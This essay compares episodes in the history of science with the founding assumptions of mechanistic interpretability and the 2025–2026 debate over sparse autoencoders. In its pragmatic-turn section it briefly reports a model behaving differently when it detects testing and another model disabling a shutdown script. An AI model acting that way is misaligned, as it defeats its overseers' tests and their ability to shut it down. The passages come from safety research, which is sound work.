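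Tjio and Levan (1956), in *The Chromosome Number of Man*, used cultured lung cells from four human embryos. They shortened the salt treatment, added a drug that stops cells mid-division, and gently flattened the cells so that the chromosomes lay in one plane. They counted 46 chromosomes in 261 of 265 cells. In the other four, which were doubtful, they counted 47 or 48, perhaps because stray chromosomes had been pressed into the group.

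Tjio and Levan also discounted some awkward results: they disregarded cells with fewer than 46 chromosomes because those cells looked damaged. But they took seriously the main objection to their finding, that two chromosomes might have gone missing. They flattened some cells while watching through the microscope and saw that no chromosomes escaped. They also considered whether lung cells might naturally lose two chromosomes, and pointed out that one kind of tissue they had studied in mice and rats always had the full set.

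While preparing their paper, Tjio and Levan learned that Eva Hansen-Melander and two colleagues had repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes in human liver cells the previous year, but had suspended the study because they could not find all 48. Tjio and Levan also re-examined published photographs of human chromosomes and thought many of them fitted 46 better than 48.

They declined to say that all human cells have 46 chromosomes until someone had checked the cells that produce sperm. Charles Ford and John Hamerton soon checked them and confirmed the number. By May 1958, Marthe Gautier and colleagues had found an extra chromosome in children with Down syndrome, so the exact count mattered for medicine. *The discovery of the human chromosome number in Lund, 1955–1956* (Harper, 2006) attributes the long delay in establishing the correct count to the need for several new techniques and the influence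 of conclusions that researchers had already accepted.

### From single neurons to populations

The third case has no clear winner. In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow published "Single Units and Sensation: A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology?" He proposed five "dogmas", which he called speculative. One was that researchers should explain perception at the level of individual cells, and another was that the senses represent the world with as few active neurons as possible. Barlow also proposed that a high-level neuron stands for a pattern about as complex as the meaning of a word, and that it fires faster when that pattern is more certain to be present.

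The doctrine suited the available equipment. For decades, neuroscientists mostly recorded one neuron at a time with a fine electrode and looked for the stimulus that made it fire most. This led to important discoveries, including neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular angle. But the method could show only what a single neuron does. In 2005 Olshausen and Field warned that it also biased the sample toward neurons that were active and responded clearly, because researchers were more likely to find and study them.

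Recording many neurons at once let researchers measure things that single-neuron recordings could not, such as shared noise. If 100 neurons carry the same signal and their noise is independent, averaging them reduces the noise variance to 1% of a single neuron's. If each pair has a noise correlation of 0.1, about 11% remains, and adding more neurons cannot reduce it below 10%. Recordings made one neuron at a time are therefore not enough to calculate how accurately the group represents the signal.

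A neuron's activity can also change without causing movement because another neuron cancels its effect. Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates, each normally 20 spikes per second. If one rises to 30 and the other falls to 10, each has changed by half, but the total is still 40. Matthew Kaufman and colleagues reported in 2014 that the motor cortex of monkeys does something similar while they prepare to reach for a target. A researcher who recorded only the first neuron might conclude that it causes movement and be puzzled when the arm stays still.

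Shreya Saxena and John Cunningham reviewed such findings in "Towards the Neural Population Doctrine" (2019) and argued that in many brain regions, the population is the essential unit of computation. They called this a classic idea that new data had revived. In "The Population Doctrine in Cognitive Neuroscience" (2021), Becket Ebitz and Benjamin Hayden wrote that the population doctrine was catching up with the older single-neuron doctrine. They treat a population's activity as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and study directions, subspaces and curved surfaces within it. Interpretability researchers use the same geometry for artificial networks.

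Almost fifty years after Barlow's paper, the population view had narrowed the single-neuron doctrine without refuting it. Some neurons seem to behave much as he proposed. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues found neurons in human patients that responded to many different pictures of one famous person and to little else the patients were shown. But researchers no longer assume that explaining neurons one at a time will explain the whole system.

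### A belief spread by citation

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) examined a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers held that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard, collected all the English-language medical literature that addressed the claim and mapped how the papers cited one another. He did not run experiments to test the claim itself.

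The map contained 242 papers and 675 citations. Greenberg identified the ten most authoritative papers using a method similar to how search engines rank web pages. All ten supported the claim, but only four contained data on whether the molecules were present in patients' muscle. Those four came from the same laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data.

Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Two more papers came from the laboratory behind the four authoritative papers and reported that some of the molecules also appeared in other muscle diseases, so those molecules were not specific to this one.

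Greenberg identified several kinds of distortion:

| Distortion | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignoring papers that conflict with the claim | The six critical papers received 6% of 214 citations to papers with data |
| Amplification | Supporting the claim by citing papers that have no data on it | 95% of citation chains passed through four review papers by one group |
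| Diversion | Citing a paper but changing what it implies | Three papers cited a study as confirmation, though it found nothing in three of its five patients |
| Transmutation | Turning a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | "May represent early changes" became a statement that the protein appears first |
| Dead-end citation | Citing a paper that does not address the claim | 9 of 37 citations about when the protein appears |
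| Back-door invention | Citing conference abstracts as if they were full papers | 17 citations to 12 abstracts |

Amplification can make support look much larger than it is. Suppose five new papers each cite the same four reviews, and each review cites the same four experiments. These 36 citations form 80 chains leading from a new paper to an experiment, though nobody has collected any new data. In Greenberg's map, supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while supportive chains grew 777-fold to 220,553, compared with 28 chains for the critical view.

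To test the effect of citation bias, Greenberg simulated a literature in which every supportive statement also acknowledged comparable critical findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities themselves. In the real literature, no paper had rebutted them, but researchers had not mentioned them, and neither had any review article.

Greenberg suggests that negative results spread poorly because there is little more to write about something an experiment did not find. Researchers may also benefit from joining the prevailing view, for example when they apply for grants. He asked the US National Institutes of Health for 27 funded proposals, received nine, and found citation bias or invention in eight. The nine were apparently the most relevant ones, so they are weak evidence about grant proposals in general.

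Much of this can happen without any intent to mislead. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Dorothy Bishop describes giving talks on the genetics of children's language problems and regularly citing three twin studies that agreed. For a year or two she forgot to mention a fourth that disagreed, though she had worked with its authors and knew the findings well. She noticed only when she checked the literature for a review.

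Greenberg's study is limited because he had to judge what each statement meant, and a second person checked only 17% of the papers. The study showed that, about 15 years after the first papers, much of the belief's authority came from repetition and the data against it still needed to be addressed, but it did not disprove the belief.

### What separates commitment from inheritance

Productive commitments and inherited assumptions can be stated with equal confidence. Sachs was confident about 48 chromosomes, and astronomers were just as confident about Newton's theory when they searched for Neptune. How researchers respond when a result does not fit is a better way to tell the two apart.

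Kuhn thought that firm expectations help scientists notice anomalies, and the chromosome count partly supports this. Hansen-Melander and her colleagues expected 48 chromosomes, so they noticed that two were missing. But they treated the discrepancy as a problem with their own work and stopped, as one would also expect from Kuhn's account of normal science. A precise expectation helps a field only if someone reports the mismatch and others take the report seriously.

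Explaining away an awkward result can be good practice. Martin and Lynch point out that experimenters have to discount some anomalies, since equipment fails and people make mistakes. Lakatos's criterion helps researchers judge such an explanation by whether it predicts anything they can check. If sectioning had cut some of Painter's chromosomes in two, the extra pieces should be absent from whole cells. If the salt treatment had made Tjio and Levan's cells lose two chromosomes, an observer should sometimes see chromosomes leaving the cell. In the beta amyloid literature, researchers did not even try to explain the contrary results away.

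Repeated confirmation is also weaker evidence than it seems when the studies share a source of error. The 40 studies that confirmed the count of 48 human chromosomes were mostly done with similar methods by people who expected to find 48, and the four central papers on beta amyloid came from one laboratory. A single study designed to rule out the main alternative can be more informative than any number of studies that would probably have reached the same result whether or not the assumption was true.

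Practical success can also hide a wrong assumption. The Wassermann test detected syphilis even though its inventors had misunderstood how it worked, and the incorrect human chromosome count of 48 was good enough for species catalogues. A practical use tests an assumption only if being wrong would change the outcome. For example, a wrong chromosome count would have changed the outcome when diagnosing Down syndrome.

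Interpretability has examples of both kinds of response. When linear probes failed to find the board state in the Othello model, Nanda and colleagues kept the linearity assumption and looked for different labels. This resembled the search for Neptune, because it led to a prediction that could have failed but held. Olah's suggestion that superposition hides families of features in language models is still untested, as Vulcan was before anyone had looked for it. The suggestion would become a productive use of the assumption if researchers predicted which families would appear once they had undone superposition, and then found them.

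### Where the comparisons fit interpretability

Cell theory is a fitting comparison because Olah and colleagues accepted in "Zoom In" that one of their three claims might fail, as Schwann's third claim, about how cells form, did. Universality is closest to that third claim, because research on circuits could continue without it. Linearity is harder to give up. Biologists could confirm that tissues consist of cells without knowing how cells form, but researchers who use sparse autoencoders assume linearity before they see any of the units they are looking for.

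The chromosome count is a closer match to how interpretability researchers use their tools. Researchers examining overlapping chromosomes or a large dictionary of latents have to decide what counts as one unit, and their expectations can influence that decision. Clearer images could settle the number of chromosomes because cytologists agreed on what a chromosome was, but interpretability researchers have no agreed definition of a feature, and a better autoencoder will not provide one.

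Later chromosome research suggests that interpretability researchers are missing a list of the features they should expect to find. Since the 1950s, laboratories have arranged chromosomes in numbered pairs by length and other characteristics. Martin and Lynch compare this to taking attendance instead of counting a crowd, because it shows which chromosomes are missing or extra. Researchers can check for missing features in a toy network, where they chose the features themselves. They have no such list for a language model, so even a very large dictionary cannot show them which features it lacks.

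The neuroscience case shows the risk of letting a method determine the unit of explanation. "Zoom In" borrowed several of its methods for studying neurons from visual neuroscience, although the neuroscientist Brian Wandell had urged Olah and colleagues to pay attention to families of neurons too. Interpretability researchers then moved from neurons to directions, much as neuroscientists moved from neurons to populations. But interpretability researchers could record every neuron from the beginning, so they didn't change because of a new instrument. They changed largely because they thought superposition had made neurons unreadable, which is one reason some of them could return to neurons when they began to doubt that explanation.

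The two fields may also be wrong to look for a single best unit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the idea that networks are built from features as a core working assumption of mechanistic interpretability. It argues that biologists usefully study organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one, and that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps them understand, predict and change the network. On that view, neurons and directions could both be useful, but researchers would still need evidence for any particular claim about either, such as that a model stores more features than it has dimensions.

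Greenberg's case concerns how people cite one another, so it does not depend on any similarity between muscles and neural networks. Cho and colleagues cited a study of seven small models as having demonstrated superposition in transformers generally. This strengthened the claim in the way Greenberg called transmutation, although the original study was already confident. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (2024) describes such errors as harder to detect than a wrong name or date, because a reader has to compare the citing sentence with the original paper.

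None of the reviews in Greenberg's map mentioned the critical data on beta amyloid. In interpretability, by contrast, the 2024 surveys and the 2025 agenda all discuss objections to linearity, so researchers can find these objections in the same works that teach the methods. A map like Greenberg's could show how often researchers repeat the objections when they cite the claims.

Interpretability researchers also have a great practical advantage over Painter and these other scientists in testing their assumptions. They can rerun a network on the same input with one neuron changed, or train it again from a different random start, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. They can also record every activation, make exact copies, randomise the weights as a control, and retrain the network with one change to its design or data. Cammarata did this with InceptionV1 to check whether its neurons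 had to be hard to read.

This makes leaving an assumption untested for decades harder to excuse, but the advantage is greatest for small networks. Retraining one of the largest language models several times would be extremely expensive, and outside researchers usually cannot see the weights of commercial models. They can run the cheap tests on models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, but applying the results to the largest models depends on universality.

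## Does interpretability have a paradigm, and is it in crisis?

Researchers often call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it has not yet settled on shared concepts and methods. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that the field had them from the start, having taken almost everything from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older tradition of explaining thought with networks of simple units. Lee Sharkey, who works at Goodfire, helped introduce sparse autoencoders to the field in 2022 and was the first author of the 2025 research agenda.

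### An inherited paradigm and two waves

Neuroscientists and connectionists already held that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that several representations can be added together in one vector. Sharkey traces the last idea to Smolensky. Interpretability's methods are old too. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel looked for the images that most excited a neuron, and neuroscientists have long cooled or burned brain tissue to see what stops working, much as interpretability researchers switch off parts of a network.

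Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two "waves", or smaller paradigms with their own methods and standards. The first ran from about 2012 to 2021 and centred on neurons. Many machine learning researchers then doubted that networks had any interpretable structure, so simply documenting some was a contribution. Polysemantic neurons brought this wave to a crisis, although neuroscientists had been studying similar neurons, under the name "mixed selectivity", since perhaps 1998. The second wave began with the toy models of 2022. Researchers now explained polysemantic neurons by superposition and turned to sparse dictionaries, which neuroscientists had used since the 1990s.

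Sharkey thinks the second wave entered its own crisis, in Kuhn's sense, in 2025. He lists these anomalies:

- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature.
- Researchers have no general way to identify features with several dimensions, or to tell where one ends and another begins.
- The theory does not explain why features have the geometry they do.
- Small dictionaries miss features, and the entries in larger ones are not basic units.
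- Feature splitting and absorption suggest that sparsity is the wrong thing to optimise.
- It is unclear what it means for one representation to span several layers or attention heads.
- Dictionaries have had mixed results on practical tasks.

Some problems on this list are more serious than others. Splitting and absorption are faults of sparse autoencoders, which can fail even on artificial data that fit the superposition hypothesis exactly. The lack of a definition of "feature" is more serious because researchers cannot count features without one, and so cannot show that a network has more features than dimensions. Sharkey suspects that many of the field's other conceptual problems follow from this lack.

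### Is the dispute only about a word?

Sharkey calls his own argument "vague and handwavy", and accepts that someone who sees the field as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic. In a reply to the post, Adam Shai agreed that the field had inherited its ideas from neuroscience but was more pessimistic about them. Researchers have had several years to study intelligent systems that are easy to experiment on, and Shai took the limited progress as weak evidence that the framework is wrong. He also asked what a typical researcher should do differently if the field has a poor paradigm instead of none. Sharkey wasn't sure it made a difference to what anyone should do.

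Another commenter, TsviBT, asked what people should say instead of "pre-paradigmatic" when they mean that there is "no remotely satisfactory paradigm" for the parts of the field that matter. TsviBT and Sharkey can both be right, because Sharkey is describing what researchers share and TsviBT is asking whether it works. The surveys and courses of 2024 show that researchers do share a good deal.

Other researchers who think the field lacks a good paradigm complain more specifically that its main hypotheses seldom predict anything. Researchers credit the linear representation hypothesis when a search for a linear feature succeeds, but when the search fails they can blame the data, the model or their choice of concept. The Othello case partly answers this complaint, because the hypothesis led researchers to look for a linear code that earlier probes had missed. But one would expect a working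 paradigm to produce many such cases.

Philosophers have offered help with the missing definition. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a network, such as a direction, and for something in the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first a representation's vehicle and the second its content. This distinction separates the question of what a model represents from the question of what form the representation takes. Linearity is a claim about vehicles. Superposition is the claim that a network represents more contents than there are dimensions available to the vehicles, so testing it requires a way to count contents.

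*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls interpretability a "strange science". Interpretability researchers already have a network's equations, including every weight, and have to run experiments to understand them, whereas physicists observe nature and look for the equations behind it. Features are not visible in the network's equations, so researchers have to posit them, as physicists posited subatomic particles.

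Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that no method can find features without assumptions. Every sparse autoencoder assumes sparsity and linearity, for example, and the TopK design also assumes that small activations are rarely important. They don't regard this as a reason to stop, because unsupervised methods need some assumptions to work at all, but they see a danger in researchers believing they have made none.

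Ayonrinde and Jaburi also name an assumption that underlies the other three. This "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the conjecture is false.

### DeepMind's negative result

For Sharkey, the last straw was a report from Google DeepMind in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether the method helped with a task that people outside interpretability cared about. They chose detecting harmful intent in prompts, including prompts with a "jailbreak", text meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

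The researchers predicted that a classifier using only a few latents would work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe. A probe can use every dimension of the activations, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A classifier limited to a few latents for concepts such as danger or violence should not pick up those differences.

The team trained both kinds of classifier on 4,046 prompts, using activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. It then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as instructions to count the words in a harmful request (in the training set) or to repeat one in capitals (in the test set).

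Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the unfamiliar set, the linear probe scored the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. No single latent could fit even the training prompts well. About 20 latents together could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar set. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

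The autoencoder lost some of the relevant information. When the team trained linear probes on its reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals, performance fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The autoencoders failed a fair test, but the result is much weaker evidence about superposition or linearity. The probe succeeded, as one would expect if harmful intent can be read along a direction, and the latents could have done badly for several reasons. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, that the autoencoders may have missed or blurred the right concepts, or that they may have captured the accidental patterns just as well. They suspect a mixture of these.

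The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the latents that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed such differences before training the final classifiers, so the probe that outperformed the autoencoders had also benefited from them. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also expose flaws in a dataset, and that latents rarely improved on ordinary probes. The two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

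Autoencoders also performed poorly at steering at first. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark that compares ways of controlling a model's output, found that prompting worked better than every other method, with fine-tuning second. Jørgensen and Hansen offered a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), reporting that autoencoders could perform about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, if researchers selected and labelled the latents properly. Some of the earlier failures may therefore reflect how people used the autoencoders.

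Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that steering with a single latent for reasoning worked better on mathematics problems than steering with the difference between two average activations, and equally well on following instructions. Xie also noted that the latent had much the same effect as adding a guiding token to the text, which suggests a good prompt might have worked as well.

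Smith and colleagues worried that clear successes were so hard to find, given how much effort the field had put in. They did not think any one negative result should change many minds. They stopped prioritizing basic research on autoencoders but kept the method as one tool among others.

### Taking apart the weights

Sharkey proposes taking apart a network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced this approach, called parameter decomposition. It looks for simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. For example, if one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should not change the network's output on text that does not use this fact. Sharkey calls these components mechanisms, and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a mechanism.

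The requirement that the components add up to the original weights should prevent feature splitting. Suppose a layer multiplies some quantity by 1 in every context. An autoencoder-like method could learn three latents that each multiply by 1, with a different one active in each of three contexts. Three weights of 1 add up to 3, so they are not a valid decomposition of the original weight. Three weights of ⅓ are valid, but every context then needs all three, so splitting gains nothing.

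Shai found the proposal hard to tell apart from the second wave. He rewrote Sharkey's description with "activation" in place of "parameter", and the result still read well. Sharkey replied that he had never called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, or even a new wave. He had designed it to solve the second wave's problems, so he expected it to keep most of the second wave's ideas.

When Sharkey wrote his post, the method worked only on very small networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the method more practical, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a new version, VPD, to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD breaks each weight matrix into pieces that each read from one direction and write to one direction. It used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available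 pieces and needed an average of 205 at each position in a text.

Two findings are relevant to the anomalies. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number, the number in use, by a slightly different count, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, transcoders given larger dictionaries used nearly all of the additional latents. VPD also produced pieces that worked across several attention heads, such as a pair that directs attention to recent tokens, so researchers would not need a separate theory for representations that span heads.

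The copy is far from exact. With every piece switched on, the decomposed model predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With only the pieces that VPD marked as needed for each input, it did as well as the original had after about 12%. In principle, removing any combination of the other pieces should be harmless. A brief search for the most damaging combinations found some that did moderate harm, but a search eight times as long found some that wrecked the model's output. VPD's advantage over transcoders in balancing accuracy and sparsity also disappeared when the researchers trained both for the same goal.

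VPD has its own assumptions. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network is modular, with different parts used on different inputs. They reward decompositions that need few pieces at a time, and they equate simplicity partly with reading and writing along single directions. They also allow more pieces than a matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition, but it does not test whether superposition is present. An autoencoder makes similar assumptions about activations, but parameter decomposition is further constrained because its pieces must add up to the network's fixed weights.

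Another obstacle is that decomposing large models would take vast amounts of computing power, according to Vigouroux and Sharkey in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. They propose extracting only the components that handle chosen inputs and leaving the rest of the network as one large remainder.

### The pragmatic turn

DeepMind's team drew a different lesson and gave up on fully reverse engineering networks, as Nanda and seven colleagues announced in late 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They now start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. In the interviewer Robert Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead".

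Their main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, apparently because the model detected that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this detection from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple steering. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, and DeepMind's researchers fixed this without examining the network's internals. They read the model's written reasoning, suspected that conflicting instructions were the cause, and made the priority of the shutdown clear in the prompt. After that, the model always complied.

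The team later thought it had learned little about the value of autoencoders in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. It had measured progress by how accurately and sparsely autoencoders reconstructed activations, without knowing how much error was acceptable. It learned more from tasks on which a simpler method could outperform autoencoders.

One critic replied that this way of choosing projects would steer people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team accepted that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought that too many already did. Another worry is that researchers will focus on measurable tasks at the expense of understanding. A method can improve a safety score even if nobody learns how the model works, and a real discovery may not improve any score. Nanda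 and colleagues answer that a task can measure understanding, as when one group trains a hidden goal into a model and another group has to find it.

A more favourable commenter quoted Kuhn's remark that paradigms win their status by solving problems that practitioners consider acute. By that standard, the pragmatic turn could help the field reach a better paradigm, but it doesn't provide one. The turn also changes which assumptions matter, because researchers who use probes and steering vectors can do without superposition and universality but still rely on the weak linearity assumption that some useful concepts correspond to directions.

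Dictionary-based work also continued, so "crisis" describes the mood of part of the field better than that of the whole field. Sharkey himself praised Anthropic's circuit tracing in 2025, and the DeepMind team credits autoencoders with unexpected discoveries, such as signs that a model plans ahead or represents whether it has facts about a person. Smith and colleagues thought that Matryoshka autoencoders, a newer design, had made substantial progress on absorption. Researchers who kept working on dictionaries treated problems like absorption as ordinary ones to solve, which is how scientists in Kuhn's account treat most anomalies.

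### Is the whole project mistaken?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) blame the field's failures on "a flawed foundational assumption", namely that a model's behaviour comes from specific processes that people can understand. This assumption is more basic than superposition, and it is close to the conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider indispensable.

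Their main argument is that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather. Meteorologists do not follow individual molecules, and they would gain little if they could. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth of a terabyte. Anything that short has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They add that if a short description did capture everything, engineers could presumably build a much smaller model.

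They also point to a decade of methods that attracted excitement and then disappointed. One was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier. A 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. In another case, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task, but their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

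The argument from compression is a strong objection to a short summary of an entire model, but a weaker one to explanations of particular behaviours, which can be as long as the behaviour requires and leave out the rest of the model. Williams and colleagues also reject the charge that the field is reductionist, arguing that a mechanism need not be at the lowest level.

Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. Researchers using it look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress those patterns. As one reader pointed out, this approach also assumes that concepts have linear codes that researchers can extract. These critics of the field have therefore kept linearity, one of its three founding assumptions.

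### What the return to neurons changes

Researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic went back to studying neurons in late 2026 but kept most of their methods, including collecting the texts that activate a unit and switching the unit off. These methods belong to the paradigm that Sharkey says the field inherited. The unit of study changed, as it did in 2022, so under his scheme the return to neurons could at most begin a third wave. That would be an odd wave, since it would study the same unit as the first.

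Returning to neurons does remove some of his anomalies. A network comes with its neurons, so researchers don't have to choose a dictionary's size, and two teams studying the same model cannot end up with different lists of units. Feature splitting and absorption also disappear, because they are faults of learned dictionaries. The problems with the concept of a feature remain. Nobody has defined a feature, a circle representing the months can still be spread over many neurons, and the residual stream has no neurons. So far, the return to neurons looks like a correction within the paradigm, aimed at learned dictionaries and the explanation of polysemanticity that had justified them.

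It is too early to say how far the correction will go. Apart from Transluce's earlier circuits, the main work supporting it is only weeks old, and a paradigm change in Kuhn's sense requires most of a field to adopt the new one.

Parameter decomposition could help test the case for going back to neurons. VPD can place its pieces along any direction, and its training doesn't explicitly reward matching single neurons. If its pieces inside the blocks of neurons usually turned out to be single neurons, this would be evidence that neurons are the natural units there. If they regularly cut across neurons and predicted the effects of interventions better, the case would be weaker.
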